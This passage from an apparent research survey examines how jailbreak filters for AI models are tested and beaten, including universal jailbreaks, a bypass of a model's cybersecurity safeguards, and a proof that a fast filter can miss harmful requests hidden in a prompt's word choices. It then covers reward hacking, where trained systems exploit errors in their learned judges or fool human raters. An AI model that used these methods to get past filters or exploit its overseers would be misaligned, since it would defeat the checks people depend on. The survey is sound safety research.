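Sharma and colleagues also explain why partial protection may be enough against this threat. Suppose building a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In the earlier example, an attacker with 100 attempts was almost certain to succeed because one success was enough, whereas this attacker needs all ten steps to succeed. A universal jailbreak removes the defender's advantage because it works on nearly every step, so Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

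A later version required little enough computation to be practical. It let through 4.4% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the model without filters. It increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. However, the test used fixed attacks, some of them designed to get around filters, so the 4.4% is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop people who can adapt to the system.

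Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public trial in February 2025 in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four people did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would usually have to test an answer by trying to follow it. Anthropic also did not update the filters during the week.

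### The second generation

The first filters judged prompts and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer so that it made sense only when read with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt filter with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt. They then reduced the computation needed by adding the two-stage screening described earlier, and later replaced the first stage with a probe.

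A probe is a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is awkward, because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards calling that shared opening 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token t by

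wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's suspicion score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, a token that scores 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless and learn mainly from the passages it finds most suspicious. A confident false alarm also gets a large weight, so training penalises it heavily.

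If the probe's score is high enough, the system runs a second classifier and combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Paid attackers tested the four systems compared in the table. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Queries by attackers | Refusals in normal use |
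|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, retested | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing, adding about 1% by Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's headline 87% drop in refusals is relative to the 2025 version, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third relative to the first-generation system in the table.

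The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. If its flaws were as easy to find as those of the first generation, attackers would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards between tests.

The final test also did not include every kind of attacker. The paid participants found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. They had found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a later paper from AISI, reports that an automated attack found a universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers in about 660,000 queries. It does not specify which generation of the classifiers the attack beat.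 AISI notes that Anthropic designed these filters to stop less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets, and that the attack took months to develop.

Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. But the image filters of Metzen et al. and Feinman et al. also read activations, and attackers who could compute gradients evaded them. Users of a commercial chatbot can't compute gradients, so some of the probe's protection may come from their limited access. That protection would be less reliable for a model whose weights anyone can download.

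### Why the results differ so much

Nasr and colleagues' search usually beat an injection detector within a few dozen queries, while attackers testing Anthropic's filters found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts. Part of the gap is due to different criteria for success. An injection succeeds if the agent takes one unwanted action, but a flaw is high-risk only if it yields detailed answers to at least six questions. Anthropic's filters are also much larger than the injection detectors, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters were more robust.

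How well a filter works probably also depends on the subject. Few people need detailed help with nerve agents, so a filter can block almost anything close to that topic without bothering many users. Planted instructions can look like ordinary office messages, such as a request to forward a file, so a filter that blocked all such messages would make the agent useless. If this explanation is right, guard models should do best where the forbidden subject is narrow and rare in ordinary use, and worse where it overlaps with everyday work.

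### When the forbidden subject is everyday work

Claude Fable 5 is an example of the harder case. Anthropic released it in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and biology, and when a filter blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. This is much higher than the 0.05% for weapons questions, although a session can contain many requests.

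Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted exports of the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic retrained the filter, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

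The new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Because the filter was trained to stop that technique, the 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic can fix a known weakness within weeks, but almost no evidence of how well the filter would block a new technique. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its release and that Anthropic rejected the claim.

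Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and it wanted to release the model for other work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A filter's apparent strength can therefore change greatly within two months, and a test result applies only to the settings in force at the time.

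### A theorem about fast filters

These tests leave open whether a better filter could solve the problem. The theorem of Ball and colleagues shows that for some language models, no fast prompt filter can. Let G be a program that writes innocent prompts with enough variety. Then there are a program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ such that

- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, and
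- if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts written by G′ from prompts written by G.

A useful filter has to accept nearly all of G's prompts. Since it cannot distinguish them from the harmful prompts, it also accepts nearly all of the harmful ones.

The usual time-lock puzzle makes the solver start with 2 and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a number N. If N = 35 and t = 10, the solver does ten squarings in order and ends at 16. The creator can take a shortcut because they know that 35 is 5 × 7. Ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, and the creator can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by 4 × 6 = 24, which is 16. They then only have to work out 2¹⁶, which also leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 35. In real puzzles, N is hundreds of digits long, so nobody else can find its factors, and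 t can be in the billions. The assumption is that no one can speed up the squaring, even with many computers working in parallel.

The attacker locks the harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices that any writer makes between equally good wordings. A prompt with 300 free choices between two words can carry 300 binary digits. To a fast filter, these choices look as random as those in an innocent prompt. M′ reads the digits back and solves the puzzle. G needs variety because if it always wrote the same few prompts, there would be too few choices to hide the puzzle in. Roger's timestamps gave an attacker the same kind of freedom.

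Ball and colleagues also prove several related results:

- If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, even a filter slower than the model can fail, as long as it cannot break the encryption.
- Some harmful outputs are indistinguishable from safe ones to any efficient filter. This proof defines harm in a specially constructed way, and it matters only where harm is hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan.
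- Filters that rewrite prompts face a similar limit, provided that a sufficiently robust method exists for hiding a watermark in text.

Ball and colleagues answer the objection that M′ is contrived by arguing that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum smart contract. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't make any particular chatbot more likely to have the weakness.

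Deployed systems also have defences that the theorem does not cover. If M′ solved the puzzle and then gave weapons instructions in plain English, a filter on its output could recognise them. The theorem also assumes a filter that cannot examine the model's internal workings, whereas Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations while it answers. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. The theorem supports this only for filters outside the model and weaker than it.

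A filter as capable as the model avoids the speed gap that the main theorem depends on. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic already uses. After each response, the system asks Claude itself whether the conversation was potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, at a 1% false alarm rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues say it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

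Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not how much misuse the check catches or how well it resists an adaptive attacker. Willison's objection applies here too, since a text that gets Claude to help might also get it to judge the conversation harmless. The check runs only after Claude has responded, so it can help the operator find and ban an attacker but cannot block the response.

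## Realism constraints on AI systems optimised against a learned reward

The attackers discussed so far have been people, or programs that people ran against a model. An AI system can also take on the attacker's role through its own training. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise its average score from the reward model. This training reinforces any answer that scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates.

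### Why training turns a system against its judge

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean (2023) distinguish a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper models that developers use to train or check it. They argue that the main system will learn to exploit a helper's errors if training rewards it for doing so. Neither the system nor its developers need to intend this, since simple search programs already find adversarial inputs.

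The risk therefore depends on how developers use the helper. Gleave and McLean's subjective rating is high when a reward model supplies the training signal. It is low to medium for imitation learning, in which the system only copies demonstrations, and for tools that only inspect a finished system. But if developers adjust and retrain a system each time it fails an inspection, the system gets repeated chances to pass by fooling the tool.

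Greater capability may not remove the errors. Gleave and McLean cite an attack on the Go program KataGo. An opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. This is good evidence that a very capable system can have exploitable errors, though KataGo plays Go rather than judging another system's outputs.

A related argument concerns systems that search over every plan they could carry out, score each one with a learned grader, and pick the plan with the highest score. In such a system, a bad plan that the grader greatly overrates beats a good plan that it scores correctly. The more plans the system considers, the more overrated the winner tends to be. If all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve, the winner is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations when there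 are three plans and 4.9 when there are a million.

Some AI safety researchers conclude that such designs are hopeless, because the grader would have to be right about every possible plan, including plans that manipulate it. The calculation supports the weaker conclusion that the danger grows with the amount of search. Limiting how far the search can stray from ordinary behaviour might then be enough.

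### A price on unlikely outputs

The usual constraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty acts as a soft realism filter, lowering the score of outputs that are unlikely under the reference model instead of rejecting them. Gleave and McLean note that reward models still give high scores to some gibberish, which makes the penalty necessary.

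The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reference model produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the trained system produces it with probability π(y), then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum is over all possible outputs, and the logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. For example, if the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and the trained system gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

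Training then aims to maximise

average reward − b · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where b sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, r(y) − b · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every output, because otherwise shifting some probability from one output to another would improve the total. It follows that

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/b ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

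Suppose the reference model produces a particular bad output one time in a million, and the judge wrongly gives it a high reward while giving every other output zero. The natural log of 1,000,000 is about 13.8, so an error of about 14b cancels the output's rarity.

| Erroneous reward | Factor exp(r/b) | How often the trained system produces the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10b | 22,000 | 2.2% |
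| 13.8b | 1 million | 50% |
| 20b | 485 million | 99.8% |

The penalty is much stronger against gibberish than against ordinary-looking answers that the judge overrates. A particular string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000, has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, so the judge would have to overrate it by 184b for it to appear half the time. If the reference model flatters the user in one answer out of ten, the judge only has to overrate flattery by 2.2b for half the answers to be flattering.

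### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of increasingly optimising a system against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbot's answers.

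They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

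where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The second loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

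They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also expected their models to be too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for systems that could.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

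Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a system can usefully move from the reference model, given the number of human comparisons. In their model the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average improvement is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

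where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit, and it gives the system more room to exploit the judge's errors.

If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the useful budget is about 8.7 nats and the improvement is at most 4.2σ. With ten times as many comparisons, these figures rise only to 11.0 nats and 4.7σ, so the useful budget grows very slowly with more data.

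Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. However, the measure of true quality was again a reward model, so errors that it shares with the proxies would not show up.

Over-optimisation usually makes answers worse without causing a disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this could change as systems become more capable. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.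 However, a developer would need to know that amount in advance, and would find it hard to notice the true score falling if the judge were the only available measure.

### When a small penalty buys an unlimited reward

A KL penalty can also fail completely, depending on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the judge's score as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some system can get an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, that system is no more useful than the reference model.

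A system can raise its average score by producing extremely overrated outputs very rarely. If it raises the probability of scores above t to 1/t, those outputs alone raise the average by about 1 or more. The table compares how far this moves the system from the reference model when the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³, and when they have a light tail, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

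| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

The penalty shrinks towards zero as the system aims for rarer and more extreme errors, but only if the errors have a heavy tail rather than a light one.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit. This can fail without independence. For example, if the judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers, and selecting for high scores gains nothing.

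Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings with a gradient attack similar to GCG. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for the 13 nats of KL divergence it required. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so a different search might find larger errors.

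If most reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, which would violate the independence condition. The theorem shows that harmful systems exist within the penalty, but not that training would find them.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the judge's scores. If the scores span a range of at most 10b, the ideal trained system can produce any given output at most e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as often as the reference model. Capping is a problem where extreme outcomes matter. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

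### An uncertain reference model

The penalty also relies on the reference model giving low probability to things its designers would never want, but learning from examples doesn't establish with certainty what those things are. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the people it imitates take some harmful action one time in a thousand, when in fact they never do. It then gives the action a probability of one in 100,000. An error of 11.5b in the learned reward is enough to offset the resulting penalty, whereas a penalty based on the people's true behaviour would rule the action out entirely.

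*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a low probability if any sufficiently plausible model of the people it imitates does. With suitable settings, the resulting constraint is at least as strict as one based on the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator may give almost every action a low probability, so it has to ask a person for help. The proposal therefore assumes that someone is available to answer, possibly for as long as the system runs.

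### Sampling from plausible plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the quantiliser in 2015 as an alternative to a system that always chooses the highest-scoring plan. A designer starts with a base distribution of plausible actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected reward. The system then picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to each action's probability in the base distribution.

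Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the central bound. If D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantiliser's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose the grader mistakenly gives its highest score to a harmful plan that a person would choose once in a million times. A system that maximises the score always chooses that plan. A quantiliser that samples from the top-scoring 1% of plans a person would choose picks it at most once in 10,000 times, however large the grader's error.

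The same bound limits the expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that sampling from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected reward.

Best-of-n sampling gives a similar guarantee. An output can't be chosen unless it appears among the n samples, so it is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single sample. This bound limits how often rare disasters happen, but it doesn't stop common errors in the learned reward from making the average answer worse. Gao and colleagues found that the true score still fell under best-of-n sampling.

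The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The base distribution must rarely produce harmful actions. If a single one would be catastrophic, even 100 times a small risk may be too much.
- The bound applies to one choice. If a system samples from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the original bound, the system has to sample whole plans.
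- The part of the true reward that the grader leaves out must have an upper limit. Carey proves that if it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed reward. In all three, the quantilisers did better than systems trained to maximise that reward, which exploited its flaws. A quantiliser that used the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat pure imitation in one control task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other control task and the pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only in the pinball game, and Carey's quantilisers could fall short of it because they learned from samples of human play and only approximated the ideal method.

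Building a quantiliser for a capable system is harder. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to train one is an open problem. Sampling many outputs and keeping a good one works for short answers, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/q.

### Refreshing the judge with human feedback

Developers can also correct the reward model as the chatbot learns to exploit it. They collect human comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them, and then continue training the chatbot. The reward model then only has to be right about the answers the chatbot is likely to give before the next update, rather than about every possible answer. This resembles adversarial training of a filter, except that the attacks come from the chatbot the developers are training.

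Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k judges in turn each guide an equal part of the total distance d, the final gold score rises by

β · d · log k

Going from one judge to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same for each new judge and that the distances add up, and it must fail for large enough k. Wolf and colleagues later also found that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes.

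The method requires people to recognise a bad answer before the system has exploited the error too far. Gleave and McLean doubt that people will always be fast enough, and point out that a system may also learn to fool them. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to check the finished system against human judgements kept out of training. This check can reveal that a system has exploited the reward model, but not that it has fooled people in general.

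### Designs that do not aim for a high grade

Researchers who consider grader-based planning hopeless want to avoid pitting a planner against a grader. They distinguish a system whose goal is a high grade from one whose goal is what the grade is supposed to measure. Unlike a student who wants only good marks, a student who wants to learn the subject has no reason to look for mistakes in the marking. The second kind of system could still evaluate its plans, but it would have no reason to seek out plans that fool its own evaluation, and it could avoid lines of thought likely to produce them.

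The proposal assumes that training can produce the intended goal instead of the goal of scoring well. It includes no tested method for doing so, and training with a flawed reward could instil the wrong goal. Critics add that any system that compares plans will sometimes pick one it has overrated. People, for example, fall for scams and destructive ideologies without trying to fool themselves. Supporters reply that someone who considers three sensible plans runs a much smaller risk than a program that searches through millions for the highest score.

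Imitation learning is a simpler way to avoid optimising a grade, since it trains the system only to match demonstrations. Gleave and McLean consider it one of the safer methods for this reason, but expect the system to level off at about the performance of the people it copies. Developers who want better performance need some other signal of which outputs are good, and if that signal comes from a learned judge, training again rewards the system for exploiting the judge's errors.
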